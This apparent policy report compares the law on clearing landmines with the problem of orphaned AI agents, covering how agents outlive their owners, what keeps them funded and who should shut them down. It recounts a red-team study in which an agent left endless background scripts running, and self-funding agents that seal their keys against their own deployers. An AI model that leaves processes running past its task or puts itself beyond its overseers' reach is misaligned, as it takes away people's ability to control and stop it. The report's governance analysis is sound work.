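# Landmine clearance as a model for shutting down abandoned AI agents

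## Landmines, unexploded shells and abandoned AI agents

Landmine clearance, often called demining, is the work of finding, marking and destroying the explosives that armed forces leave behind after a war. A mine can explode without anyone firing it, so it can kill decades after the army that laid it has left or ceased to exist. Since 1907 states have agreed a series of treaties that settle who must look for these weapons, warn people about them and destroy them.

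Software now has a related problem with orphaned AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, accounts and a running program so that it can act over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent is orphaned if it still runs, or can still run, but no developer or owner looks after it or takes responsibility for it. This report compares the problem to demining because there is more than a century of law on demining and almost none on orphaned agents.

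### Mines, duds and dumped shells

In everyday speech "landmine" covers almost anything explosive in a field. The treaties draw finer lines, and those lines decide who owes what.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty defines a mine as a munition designed to be placed under, on or near the ground and to be set off by the "presence, proximity or contact of a person or a vehicle", which means the victim triggers it. The treaty bans only anti-personnel mines, the kind designed to be triggered by a person. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines, even those fitted with a device that sets them off when somebody tampers with them. The treaty also defines a "mined area" as land that is dangerous because of the presence or suspected presence of mines, so a field can qualify before anyone has found a mine in it.

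Shells, rockets, grenades and bombs come under another treaty, the United Nations' *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* of 2003, or Protocol V. In the protocol, "explosive remnants of war" means unexploded ordnance and abandoned explosive ordnance. Unexploded ordnance, or a dud, is a munition that somebody armed and then fired, dropped or launched, and that "should have exploded but failed to do so". Abandoned explosive ordnance is a munition that nobody used in the conflict, that one side left behind or dumped, and that is "no longer under control of the party that left it behind". The term excludes mines and booby-traps, though newspapers often include mines.

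Whether a shell is abandoned depends on who controls it, so an engineer cannot determine this from the shell alone. With enough time, the engineer could tell from the object whether it is a mine or a dud. If an army guarding a depot of intact shells retreats and leaves them behind, they become abandoned explosive ordnance, although nothing about the shells has changed. Under Protocol V, this is true whether or not anyone had primed or fused them.

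Orphaned agents fit this pattern well, since an agent's code can be the same the day after its owner disappears as it was the day before. Their behavior fits less well, because shells in a depot and mines in a field lie where they are until a person comes to them, while an orphaned agent may be sending emails and spending money.

In disputes over clearance, the "user state" is the one whose forces laid or fired the munitions, and the "affected state" is the one that controls the land where they now lie. These are often different states. The main duties in Protocol V do not apply to "existing" remnants, meaning those already on a state's territory when the protocol entered into force for that state. Anyone writing a rule for orphaned agents would likewise have to decide whether it covers the agents already running without an owner when it takes effect.

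### The present scale

The standard count of casualties comes from the *Landmine Monitor*, an annual report by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Its 2026 edition reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about nineteen a day. That is 10 percent more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the demining charity Mines Advisory Group. *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, gives the split as at least 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured, which leaves 44 casualties in neither group.

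Civilians made up 84 percent of the casualties whose status was known, and children made up half of the civilians whose age was known. A year earlier, Landmine Monitor (2025) had counted 6,279 casualties, 90 percent of them civilians.

Myanmar and Syria account for much of the harm. Myanmar, where the army and the militias fighting it both lay mines, had 1,891 casualties, the most of any country for the third year running. Syria had 1,602, up by more than half, as people began going home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, one of the Monitor's co-authors, called it "a post-war crisis" in an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Syria is the better comparison for abandoned agents because the danger there rose after the fighting had died down, when ordinary people came back into contact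 with leftover weapons.

The Monitor counts at least 65 states and other areas with confirmed or suspected anti-personnel mines. The UN human rights chief gave a lower figure of at least 58 in June 2026, according to Euronews' *At least 58 states and territories contaminated by landmines, UN says* (2026). Neither figure measures how much land is dangerous or how many mines are in it.

Some of this contamination is decades old. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *These weapons belong in the past* describes deminers still clearing mines from the 1990s in the Balkans, contamination in Cambodia that goes back to the 1970s, and ordnance in Laos from wars more than half a century ago. It also describes how Sirwan Nabi, a 16-year-old herding sheep in northern Iraq, picked up a small shiny object that blew off his right hand. The military value of mines can be brief by comparison. Iraq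 laid nearly nine million in the 1991 Gulf War, expecting them to delay the opposing forces for days, but those forces got through in hours.

Nobody publishes a comparable count of orphaned agents, and nothing on record suggests harm on this scale. So far, security companies mostly describe software that has working access to company systems and no one in charge of it. The case for borrowing from demining is that the two problems have a similar structure, and that there is a chance to set rules before the number of orphaned agents grows.

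### The treaties

Five agreements supply most of the law.

- Hague Convention VIII (1907) deals with contact mines at sea. It forbids unanchored ones unless they become harmless within an hour of the layer losing control of them, and it commits each state to do its utmost to remove its own mines when the war ends.
- Amended Protocol II (1996) restricts mines, booby-traps and similar devices, and requires the warring parties to record, mark and later clear their minefields. It belongs to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons whose negotiators had in mind grenades tied to doors and explosives hidden in toys, as Lieber Institute's *Tripwires to Trojans* recounts.
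- The Mine Ban Treaty (1997) prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and gives each member ten years to destroy those in the ground, with extensions on request. It has 162 members, even after five European states withdrew.
- Protocol V (2003), attached to the same 1980 convention, requires whoever controls the land to survey, mark and clear explosive remnants once active hostilities end. A user state that no longer controls the land must help where feasible.
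- The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets, a good share of which tend to fail and lie on the ground as duds. It too sets a ten-year limit for clearing them.

### What an AI agent consists of

Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, describes agents as autonomous programs that can access a user's computer, files and online services and automate almost any task.

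An AI agent is built around a model, a very large file of numbers that turns a text prompt into a reply. On its own, the model does nothing between prompts. An ordinary program sends it a goal and a record of events so far, carries out whatever action the reply calls for, adds the result to the record and repeats the cycle. Tools are the actions the program can carry out, such as sending an email, running code or placing an order. Credentials are the keys, tokens and passwords that let the agent use outside services. A service can cancel, or revoke, a credential, and from then on it refuses the agent. The program needs a machine to run on, and the model usually needs much larger machines somewhere else. The cost of this computing is charged to somebody's card, account or wallet.

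In an invented but ordinary example, an agent pays a small firm's invoices. Every morning a timer starts a program that opens the mailbox with a stored token and passes the new invoices to the model, which identifies one that is due. The program pays it through the bank's service with a second credential and logs the result. Nobody has to be present for any of this, so if the bookkeeper who set it up leaves, the timer still starts the program the next morning.

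Such an agent has a developer, who built it, a deployer, who put it to work, and a host, who owns the computers it runs on. In the invoice example, these might be a software company, the small firm and a cloud provider, with a fourth company supplying the model and charging by use. One person can also fill several roles. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on the user's own machine, so the user is both deployer and host, and the developers may not know that the installation exists. The same arrangement is possible for the model itself if it has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it.

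The three roles correspond loosely to those in mine law. A deployer resembles the user state, which put the weapons there for its own purposes. A host resembles the affected state, which has the weapons on its territory whether or not it consented. A developer is more like the arms manufacturer, which has no direct duty under the clearance treaties.

It can be unclear who is responsible for an AI agent's actions even when everyone involved is present. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports two weeks of experiments on autonomous agents that found ten substantial vulnerabilities, and it leaves the question of responsibility open for lawyers, policymakers and researchers. When an agent is abandoned, that question is still unsettled and one of the parties is gone.

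### Four ways an agent loses its owner

The best-described case is an agent left behind by a departing employee. Obsidian Security, a security vendor, defines an orphaned agent as one that keeps operating after its creator's or owner's account has been disabled or deleted. The employee built the agent legitimately, and it may even have passed a review, but the company closed the employee's account and missed the agent, whose access tokens stayed live. Suppose an analyst builds an agent that copies customer complaints from a mailbox into a sales database every night, then takes another job. The agent keeps copying the complaints, along with anything else it picks up from the mailbox, and nobody checks what it copies.

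Companies can search for such agents. A query titled *AI Agents*, written for the security software Sentinel, lists agents whose owners have left the organisation or had their accounts disabled. It works only where somebody has recorded an owner for each agent, and it misses agents whose owners still work there but have changed teams or forgotten about them. The query comes with the advice to assign a new owner. Unlike mines, a good part of the orphaned agents inside companies may be worth keeping, and those need someone to take charge of them.

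An agent can also outlast its maker. Suppose a start-up sells a booking agent to dentists, then goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. If the agent ran on the start-up's servers, it probably stops when the hosting bill goes unpaid. If the dentists installed it on their own machines, it keeps running without security fixes, and nobody is left who understands how it works. The dentists, as deployers, can still shut it down if they know they should.

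The most dramatic case, and so far the most speculative, is an agent whose owner dies or loses the key that controls it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers agents that run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain so that no single one can alter it or shut it down. The owner funds the agent's wallet, provides its computing, sets its goal, answers for the consequences and controls it with a secret key. If the owner dies or loses the key, or is an online collective whose members drift away, the network does not register the change and the wallet keeps paying. When the money runs out, the agent freezes, but anyone can restart it by sending funds, even decades later.

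The paper is design fiction built around an imaginary technical standard dated 2035. In one scene, a family has a death certificate, a will and a court order, but no address to serve them to. Some of the technology it describes already exists. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to pay for their upkeep and create successor agents. It is designed so that an agent can seal its keys inside protected hardware that even its deployer cannot open. The paper's ownerless agents are a small extrapolation from this.

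The last route is a copy that the maker never knew about. Suppose a student downloads an open-source agent, connects it to an open-weights model, gives it an email account and a forum login, and leaves it on a rented server with two years paid in advance. Each of these steps is easy. Six months later the student has lost interest. The treaty idea of abandonment fits the developers badly, because they have no record of this copy and never had control of it to lose. Only the student and the server company could do anything, and the server company sees a customer who has paid. The closest equivalent among landmines is the improvised mine, which has no factory or production record. MAG reports that the growing use of improvised mines is adding to areas that were already densely contaminated.

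These cases differ in who is left to shut the agent down. If an employee leaves, the company can still switch the agent off. If a developer goes out of business, its customers remain but often lack the expertise to do so. If an owner dies, there may be only heirs without the keys. If a copy is forgotten, its host remains but has no reason to look for it. Any scheme that makes a single party responsible will work for some abandoned agents and fail for others.

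### The question

Mine law requires states to locate mines, mark them so that people can keep away, and disable or destroy them. Which of these duties carry over to abandoned AI agents, and who should be responsible for them?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of abandoned AI agents with mines, so the one that follows cannot be checked against an earlier attempt. In related work, *Tripwires to Trojans* applies the law on booby-traps to digital devices, and writers on cyber war have likened malware that lingers in hospitals and power plants to mines that outlast a conflict. *Python Hunting*, by Stone and Stone, compares abandoned AI-controlled objects to the Burmese pythons of the Everglades, and Hu and Fangting compare them to domestic species gone feral.

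Agents differ from mines in ways that weaken the comparison. A buried mine needs no upkeep, while an agent needs money, computing and access every day it runs. People can switch off or alter an agent remotely, which deminers cannot do with a mine. An agent can also be copied, so destroying one copy may achieve little.

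## What keeps a mine or an agent active without its owner

### How old munitions stay live

A mine contains everything it needs to explode. The PMD-6, a Soviet anti-personnel mine, is a wooden box with a block of TNT inside and a pin holding back a spring-loaded striker. When somebody steps on the box, the lid pushes the pin out and the spring drives the striker into the detonator, a small tube of sensitive explosive, which sets off the TNT. Some other mines have a chemical fuze, in which a footstep crushes a glass capsule and the acid inside reacts with a powder that flashes. Both designs store their energy inside the mine, so they need no power, signal or maintenance after a soldier lays them.

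A dud shell is less predictable. The charge is usually intact, and nobody can tell from the outside how close the fuze came to setting it off.

The main explosive hardly wears out, and shells from the First World War can still detonate after more than a century. Ageing mostly damages the metal, rubber and plastic around it. *The Exploitation of Landmines in the Falkland Islands* (King, 2021) describes taking apart live mines that deminers had recovered near the coast, where Argentine forces laid them in 1982. Every main charge still worked, but some fuzes and detonators did not. Most of the Italian SB-81 anti-vehicle mines looked almost new, yet their striker springs had rusted away and their detonators no longer worked. The Argentine M1 mines were so rusty that some were hard to recognise, but a heavy brass fuze had protected the working parts, and they could still explode. Of the seven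 types King examined, three still worked and two probably did not. The other two had seized fuzes and intact explosives, so something other than a footstep might still have set them off.

Water does most of the damage, so climate matters. The widest comparison is *Scoping Study of the Effects of Aging on Landmines phase 2* (2010), by the Center for International Stabilization and Recovery (CISR) at James Madison University. In Cambodia, the wooden box of every PMD-6 the team examined had rotted, so no lid was left to push out the pin. Mud had also filled a gap in the detonator tube. None of these mines could work as designed, but when the team set fire to two of the TNT blocks, both eventually exploded because part of the detonator was still live. In Jordan, which is much drier, some metal-cased mines from the Second World War still worked. The team concluded that most mines are gradually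 failing and that few become more dangerous as they decay.

The *Vietnam Ageing Study* (2019), from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), extends this to other munitions. It reports that the vast majority of ordnance becomes safer over the decades, and that decay only rarely creates a new way for it to go off. King led the dismantling work for all three studies, so they are less independent than they look. Old mines also become harder to find, because metal detectors pick up corroded parts less well, according to GICHD's *Guide to Ageing of Explosive Ordnance in the Environment*.

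A munition that no longer works as designed may still be dangerous to move. Novik and Christensen (2024), in *Increased impact sensitivity in ageing high explosives*, tested Amatol, a mixture of TNT and ammonium nitrate, from five German munitions left in northern Norway since the Second World War. They dropped a weight onto pinches of the explosive from different heights to find the impact energy at which it reacts half the time. The textbook figure is 30 joules. One sample was close to it, at 31.6 joules, but the other four had values between 7.5 and 15.4 joules, about a quarter to half the textbook figure.

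One of those four came from a shell in a lake. While the explosive was wet, it reacted only once in ten drops at the machine's maximum setting. Once dried, it reacted at 11 joules, which suggests that a waterlogged munition can become dangerous again if it dries out. Five munitions are a small sample, and a pinch of powder between steel cylinders behaves differently from a shell in a field. Still, the disposal teams had relied on the textbook figure when they judged all five safe to move.

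Heat can also set off old munitions. In the summer of 2026, wildfires in Europe detonated weapons left over from both world wars. ABC News' *Wildfires expose — and detonate — buried bombs and mines from WWI and WWII* (2026) describes reports of blasts in France, Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, and the governor of the Belgian province of Liège confirmed a few detonations there. At Le Porge, near Bordeaux, people heard explosions, and the authorities found more than 400 Second World War shells after the fire, according to KSL's *Explosions heard as more than 400 WWII shells found in village*. Sarah Njeri, a peace and conflict scholar in London, told the Associated Press that steady temperatures and predictable rain had once kept most buried weapons dormant.

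Some munitions need stored electricity to go off, so they stop working when their batteries die. GICHD expects most commercial batteries to last a year or two at most in these conditions, though military ones may last for decades. An AI agent is closer to these munitions than to a PMD-6, because it stops when its supply stops.

### What an agent needs

An agent needs five things to keep working: a trigger, a host, a model, credentials and someone to pay.

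**Trigger.** Something has to start each round of work. In the open-source agent OpenClaw, a timer does this every 30 minutes by default. The program sends the model a checklist, and if nothing on it needs attention, the round ends. Jobs the owner has scheduled for set times and messages from outside can also start a round. If the timer stops, the agent does nothing until a message arrives, but the rest of it stays in place.

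**Host.** If the computer running an agent shuts down, the agent stops, but its files usually survive on the disk. OpenClaw keeps an agent's instructions and memory in plain text files, so anyone who restarts the machine or copies the files to another one can bring the agent back.

**Model.** Most agents get the model's replies over the internet from the company that runs it, so an outage at that company stops them.

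These companies also retire old models, usually on a date announced in advance, because keeping each one available ties up expensive computers. Requests for a retired model return an error. An owner can fix this in a few minutes by changing the model's name in the agent's settings, but an orphaned agent has nobody to do this and stops working. Retirement therefore probably shuts down some orphaned agents that no one knew about.

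Two common settings let an agent keep running when its usual model is no longer available. Some programs have a list of substitute models to try. Others request the company's latest model instead of a particular version, so the model changes when the company releases a new one. In both cases the agent carries on with a model that nobody has tested on its task. Hu and Fangting count these changes among the reasons an ownerless agent's behaviour may drift from the goal its owner set.

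**Credentials.** Some credentials expire unless the program renews them, and others last until somebody cancels them. If the invoice agent from the earlier example lost its mailbox token, it would fail at the work that needs the mailbox, but it could keep running and spending money because its host and model do not depend on the mailbox.

If an agent's hosting and model charges go to a credit card, they continue until the card expires or someone questions the bill. If they come out of a prepaid balance, the agent stops when the balance reaches zero.

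### How long a prepaid balance lasts

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an owner puts $60 into a prepaid account for an agent and then disappears. The server costs $0.24 a day. The timer calls the model every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, at $0.02 a call, which comes to $0.96. The agent therefore costs $1.20 a day to run:

$60 ÷ $1.20 per day = 50 days

If the model company halves its price, the daily cost falls to $0.72 and the agent lasts 83 days. If the agent gets into an endless exchange with another agent and calls the model once a minute, the daily cost rises to $29.04 and the money runs out in about two days. If the agent's costs were charged to a credit card, the same exchange would cost about $870 a month.

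Income has the largest effect on how long an agent can keep running. The number of days its money lasts is its balance divided by its net daily cost (daily cost minus daily income). An agent with $60 that costs $1.20 a day to run lasts 200 days if it earns $0.90 a day, and its money never runs out if it earns $1.20. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an agent that funds itself must likewise expect enough revenue to cover its model, tools, computing, storage and transaction fees. The agent also needs a reserve for bad periods.

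### Four arrangements compared

How long an orphaned agent lasts depends on who provides each of these things. The table compares four typical arrangements.

| | Company cloud account | Private computer | Open-weights model on a rented server | Own cryptocurrency wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Cloud provider | The owner | Server company | Whoever rents out computing for cryptocurrency |
| Model | Model company | Usually a model company | A copy on the server | Usually an open-weights model, paid for by use |
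| Credentials | Issued by the company | The owner's own | Set up by the owner | Partly created by the agent's program |
| Who pays | The company, in one large bill | The owner's card | The owner, often in advance | The agent's wallet |
| What ends it if nobody acts | Retirement of the model | A broken or replaced computer, or an expired card | The end of the prepaid period | An empty wallet |

A company can cut off everything its own agent depends on, but a neglected agent can keep running for years. The company pays one cloud bill for all its software, so nobody is likely to notice an agent that costs a dollar or two a day.

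An agent on a private computer usually runs for less time, because people switch computers off and replace them, but it can do more damage in that time. By default, OpenClaw can reach all the files, credentials and services on the personal machine it runs on.

An open-weights model removes the risk of retirement, because no company can withdraw a file that other people have already downloaded. Running a large model costs more because it needs expensive graphics processors, so prepaid money runs out sooner. Many people avoid this expense by paying a company to run the model for them. If that company drops the model, another may still offer it.

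The fourth arrangement needs no cardholder. According to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), an agent can already buy its own access to a model, because services such as Venice.ai sell access to open-weights models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Other companies rent out computing in the same way.

### What happened to Spore.fun's agents

The best record of wallet-funded agents comes from Spore.fun, an experiment launched in December 2024 in which agents issue tokens to pay for their upkeep. Hu and Rong (2025) studied it for four months in *Spore in the Wild*, collecting 17,214 posts by the original agent on the social network X, tracing payments on the blockchain and interviewing the developers.

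Each new agent had a token that people could buy and sell, and a fixed period, such as 14 days, to bring the token's total value to $500,000. An agent that reached the target could create new agents, and one that missed it had to shut itself down. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations, but by 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

Trading bots did much of the damage. They watched the wallets that paid for new tokens and bought up each token as soon as it appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. This wiped out an early generation of agents, and the developers had to write new launch procedures to protect later ones. The agents relied on this help even though their design barred people from intervening.

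The record suggests that most agents will struggle to cover their running costs, at least by selling tokens to speculators. But one success can fund an agent for a long time. At a hypothetical running cost of $100 a day, the surviving agent's balance would have lasted more than three years without further income. Spore.fun's developers chose to include its shutdown rule, and other wallet-funded agents need not have one.

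People could still stop the surviving agent. It found its buyers on X, which limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and can suspend bots it considers manipulative. The developers also had a kill switch for every agent. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* cites Spore.fun as an example of agents with "no human able to reach in and stop them", but Hu and Rong's account contradicts that. The protected hardware prevents a machine's owner from reading or altering the agent inside it, but not from switching the machine off, although an agent with money might be able to rent another.

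### Evidence that people leave agents running

*Agents of Chaos* gives the most detailed evidence of how agents leave things running. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent ran around the clock on its own rented virtual machine, with an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the machine's command line.

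In one set of tests, researchers looked for endless loops. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep updating the time recorded in a file and to check that the time never became stale. Ash wrote two background scripts that would repeat forever, one to update the file and one to watch it, and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash replied that the scripts would waste resources and be hard to stop later, but it left the two existing scripts running.

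In another test, the researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages. They did so for about an hour, then cancelled the scheduled jobs behind the exchange. Flux had also set up a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

Ash's scripts are the closest thing in the study to a mine because they needed little to keep running. A script that updates a file does not call a model or use outside credentials. If the model company had retired Ash's model, the agent would have stopped replying, but the scripts would have kept running until somebody ended them or the machine shut down. Whoever shuts down an agent therefore has to look for what it started as well as the agent itself.

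Other findings, however, suggest that many abandoned agents of this kind would probably have sat idle. The agents rarely used their timers to work on their own, and they kept asking their owners for instructions even when told to act independently. Scheduled jobs often failed to run until a software update on 10 February. Early on, two agents seemed unable to stop talking to each other, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. Their owner panicked and took Flux down before anyone realised this. Agents built on newer models may need less prompting.

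The study shows what agents can leave behind, but nobody in it abandoned an agent, so it cannot show how often people do. There is little better evidence on that. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch, but that figure does not show how many still run or have anyone looking after them. Surveys of companies come mostly from security vendors, which sell tools for finding stray agents and so gain from a high figure. The surveys could also miss many agents, because managers cannot report the ones they do not know about.

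### Who can cut off the supply

Unlike a mine, an agent needs a supply, so whoever controls that supply can often stop it from a distance without the owner's help.

How much a company can stop depends on which part of the agent's operation it controls. The host can stop the most, because shutting down the machine ends the program, its timers and any background scripts at once. A model company can only stop the model's replies, which leaves scripts like Ash's running. A bank or email service that refuses the agent's credentials protects itself and its customers, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. Cutting off the money works more slowly, and it may fail if the agent has savings or income.

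Many of these stops are temporary. The agent's files may remain on disk, and a frozen wallet can receive new money, so a stopped agent may start again, much as the waterlogged explosive became sensitive again after drying.

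## Who has to clear up, and who pays

A host can usually stop an orphaned agent, but that does not mean it has a duty to. Minefields present a similar mismatch, because the army that laid one may now be behind a closed border, and the state that holds the land may have had no say in laying it. Over the past century, treaties moved the main duty of clearance from the state that laid the weapons to the state that controls the ground, leaving the laying state with a weaker duty to help.

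### From the layer to the landholder

Article 5 of Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the text published by the U.S. Department of State, calls for "each Power removing its own mines" at the end of the war, except for anchored mines that one side laid off the other's coast. The side that laid those only has to report their positions, and each power clears its own waters. The convention applies only if every state fighting the war has joined it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, it has never strictly applied in any war since, although it influenced the customary law of sea mines.

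Amended Protocol II, the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), makes each party responsible for all the mines "employed by it" (Article 3(2)). Article 10 gives the work of clearing them to whoever controls the area. A party that laid mines in an area it has since lost must provide the "technical and material assistance" needed to clear them, as far as the party now in control permits, but the article does not mention money.

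Article 5 of the same protocol has a stricter rule for anti-personnel mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves. An army must clear them before it abandons the area, unless it hands the area over to another state's forces that accept responsibility for guarding and clearing it. An army that loses the ground to an enemy attack is excused until it gets the ground back. This is the closest mine law comes to a ban on orphaning. A similar rule for agents would require an owner to shut the agent down, or find someone who agrees to take it over, before abandoning it.

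Article 5(1) of the Mine Ban Treaty requires each member state to destroy all anti-personnel mines in mined areas "under its jurisdiction or control", whoever laid them. Article 6 gives members a right to seek help and requires every member "in a position to do so" to provide it. The article requires no more from a state that laid the mines than from one that has never made any.

Protocol V and the Convention on Cluster Munitions again give some responsibility to the state that used the weapons, but in weaker terms. Protocol V requires a user state that no longer controls the territory to provide technical, financial, material or human resources "where feasible", and largely lets that state judge what is feasible. Under Article 4(4) of the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), a member that used cluster munitions before joining is only "strongly encouraged" to help the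 member whose land they are on.

| Treaty | Who clears | What the layer or user owes once it has lost the area |
|---|---|---|
| Hague VIII (1907) | Each power its own mines, except off the enemy's coast | The positions of its anchored mines |
| Amended Protocol II (1996) | The party in control of the area | Technical and material help, as far as that party permits |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | The state with jurisdiction or control | No more than any other member able to help |
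| Protocol V (2003) | The party in control of the territory | Help, including money, where feasible |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | The state with jurisdiction or control | For past use, encouragement to help |

The practical argument for putting the duty on the landholder is that there is nearly always one. States that used the weapons can collapse, deny that they fired anything or remain enemies, and their engineers could not enter the land without permission anyway. The drawback is that the country that was bombed also has to pay for the clearance.

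### Weapons older than the law

Protocol V treats old munitions differently. Article 1(4) excludes them from the articles on clearance, record-keeping, protection of civilians and assistance, so only Article 7 covers them. Under Article 7, an affected state may seek help "where appropriate", and members "in a position to do so" must give it "as necessary and feasible". This duty is the same whether or not a member fired the weapons.

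Therefore, if a country joins Protocol V after a war, only the weaker article applies to the explosives left from that war. The Mine Ban Treaty, by contrast, covers every anti-personnel mine in a member's territory, however old.

A rule for agents modeled on Protocol V would apply only to those deployed after the law took effect. It would be easier to pass, since nobody would face a bill for software they had forgotten. But it would exempt the agents most likely to be orphans, because older agents have had more time to lose their owners. In its first year, the law might cover almost no orphaned agents.

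An agent's date is also harder to establish than a shell's. A shell is fired once, but an agent may get a new model, new tools and new instructions over its life, and a lawyer could argue that any of these made it a new agent. A similar problem arises under the European Union's AI Act. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide on credit, do not apply to most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An orphaned agent already on the market by then would stay exempt indefinitely if nobody updated it.

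The Mine Ban Treaty's approach probably suits agents better. Clearing an old minefield takes years, but a company that finds an old agent can assign it an owner or switch it off in an afternoon. Finding the agent takes longer, so a law could cover existing agents and give deployers and hosts a year or two to look for them.

### The Falklands

Argentine forces laid mines across the Falkland Islands during their ten-week occupation in 1982. British army engineers began lifting them after the war but stopped when several engineers were hurt. The Mine Ban Treaty took effect for the United Kingdom in 1999 and obliged it to clear the mines, even though an enemy had laid them. Clearance began in 2009, with many of the deminers recruited from Zimbabwe, and finished in November 2020. The clearance cost the United Kingdom about £44 million.

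Argentina also belongs to the treaty and claims the islands. It separately asked the other members for more time, saying that the mines lay in its territory but it could not reach them. Both states thus accepted a duty to clear the same minefields, though only the United Kingdom, which governed the islands, could do the work.

In this case the rule worked, although clearance finished only 38 years after the war. The United Kingdom was rich, the contaminated area was small, and British forces securely controlled it. The United Kingdom had no claim on Argentina for the cost, beyond the general duty to help that applies to any member able to do so.

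### Laos

Laos is a much harder case. American aircraft bombed it from 1964 to 1973 and left unexploded bomblets over a large part of the country. Laos has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so it must clear them, currently by 2030. The United States has not joined, so even Article 4(4), which only encourages past users to help with clearance, does not apply to it. The main duties in Protocol V also exclude munitions that old.

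American help has therefore been voluntary. The United States has spent more than $391 million in Laos since 1995, according to James Madison University's *U.S. Increases UXO Clearance Efforts in Laos* (2024), or roughly $13 million a year. It paid for 70 clearance teams in 2020 and 210 in 2024. In fiscal years 2021 to 2023, it paid to clear more than 108 square kilometres and destroy 155,600 pieces of ordnance.

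Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA Lao PDR Factsheet 2026* (2026) reports that Laos cleared 71.7 square kilometres of land and destroyed 71,106 bomblets in 2024, the highest annual output of any member of the convention. But Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2025* (2025) describes the programme as "decades from completion". After half a century, Laos has the legal duty to clear the land but still depends on funding from a foreign government that has no such duty and can stop paying at any time.

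### The funding freeze of 2025

The United States, for years the largest donor to mine clearance, stopped paying in January 2025, when it froze foreign aid. It had already cut its contribution by more than a third in 2024. D+C, a German development magazine, gives the shares of international funding that year as 26 percent from the United States, 13 from Germany, 9 from the European Union, 8 from Norway and 6 from Switzerland. Together these five donors supplied 62 percent of the total. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) puts that total at $761 million.

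Affected countries supplied about a fifth of the $4.3 billion spent on humanitarian demining between 2020 and 2024, according to ABC News' *Donor fatigue guts demining in Asia, as active conflicts draw away funding* (2026).

Clearance programmes in Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen, Colombia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe ended after American funding cuts, Le Poidevin (2025) reported for Reuters in *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar*. International support for victims fell by 23 percent, according to UN News (2025), which quotes Ruth Bottomley, the Monitor's funding researcher, on the sector's "dependence on a few major donors". Mines Action Canada reports that the main long-term project supporting victims in Laos shut down.

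Clearance in Laos fell less than campaigners had feared. The stop-work order arrived in the dry season, when teams clear the most land. Yet the area cleared in 2025 was only 6 percent, or about four square kilometres, below the 2024 record, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026*. The United States resumed funding and remained by far the biggest contributor.

US funding resumed piecemeal. Norwegian People's Aid's *Temporary restart of some mine clearance projects supported by the US* lists nine projects that it could resume, in Laos and six other countries, but doesn't explain what would happen afterwards. PBS News' *U.S. renews foreign aid funding to clear land mines in Cambodia* reports that a waiver let $6.36 million continue until November 2025, and that a new agreement then covered the months to April 2026. A demining team needs months of training,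 so funding that arrives half a year at a time makes it hard to keep one together.

By 2026 the United States was again paying generously for clearance in some places. It gave the HALO Trust, a British demining charity, a further $15 million for Savannakhet province in Laos, according to Vientiane Times' *United States boosts explosive clearance in Savannakhet with extra US$15 million*. It promised MAG the same sum for Xiengkhouang province, according to the same newspaper's *US provides US$15 million for UXO clearance in Xiengkhouang*.

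But the aid came with new conditions. In September 2026 Norwegian People's Aid turned down 400 million kroner from the State Department because the conditions conflicted with its values and with Norwegian law (Norwegian People's Aid, *Landmines*). *Trump's Anti-DEI Agenda Threatens to Slash Land Mine Disposal Efforts Globally* (Letman, 2026) describes the conditions as an expansion of the "global gag rule", which originally restricted abortion work by groups that receive American aid.

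Donors' interest also shifts over time. MAG reports that international funding increasingly goes to a few countries still at war, while other badly contaminated countries get much less. A fund for cleaning up after AI agents would have the same problem if it relied on donations. Companies would give after a scandal and lose interest a few years later, when many of the agents from that period would no longer have owners.

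### Who controls an orphaned agent

In the Mine Ban Treaty's phrase "jurisdiction or control", jurisdiction is legal authority over a place and control is the practical power to act there. One state usually has both over a piece of land, but several parties share control of an agent, and jurisdiction belongs to whichever states those parties and their machines are in.

The moral case for responsibility is strongest against the deployer, which started the agent, benefits from its work and chose which accounts it can reach. Amended Protocol II makes the party that employed a mine responsible for much the same reason. The rule works well when an employee leaves, because the employer is still there. It fails when the deployer was one person who has died, or a student who used a false name, because there is no one who can be held responsible.

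Developers usually know best how to stop their own agents, and they can spread the cost over all their customers. But a developer can stop every copy only if it keeps access to its customers' machines, and an attacker could steal that access. Making the developers of free open-source agents pay for strangers' neglected copies would mostly lead them to stop publishing.

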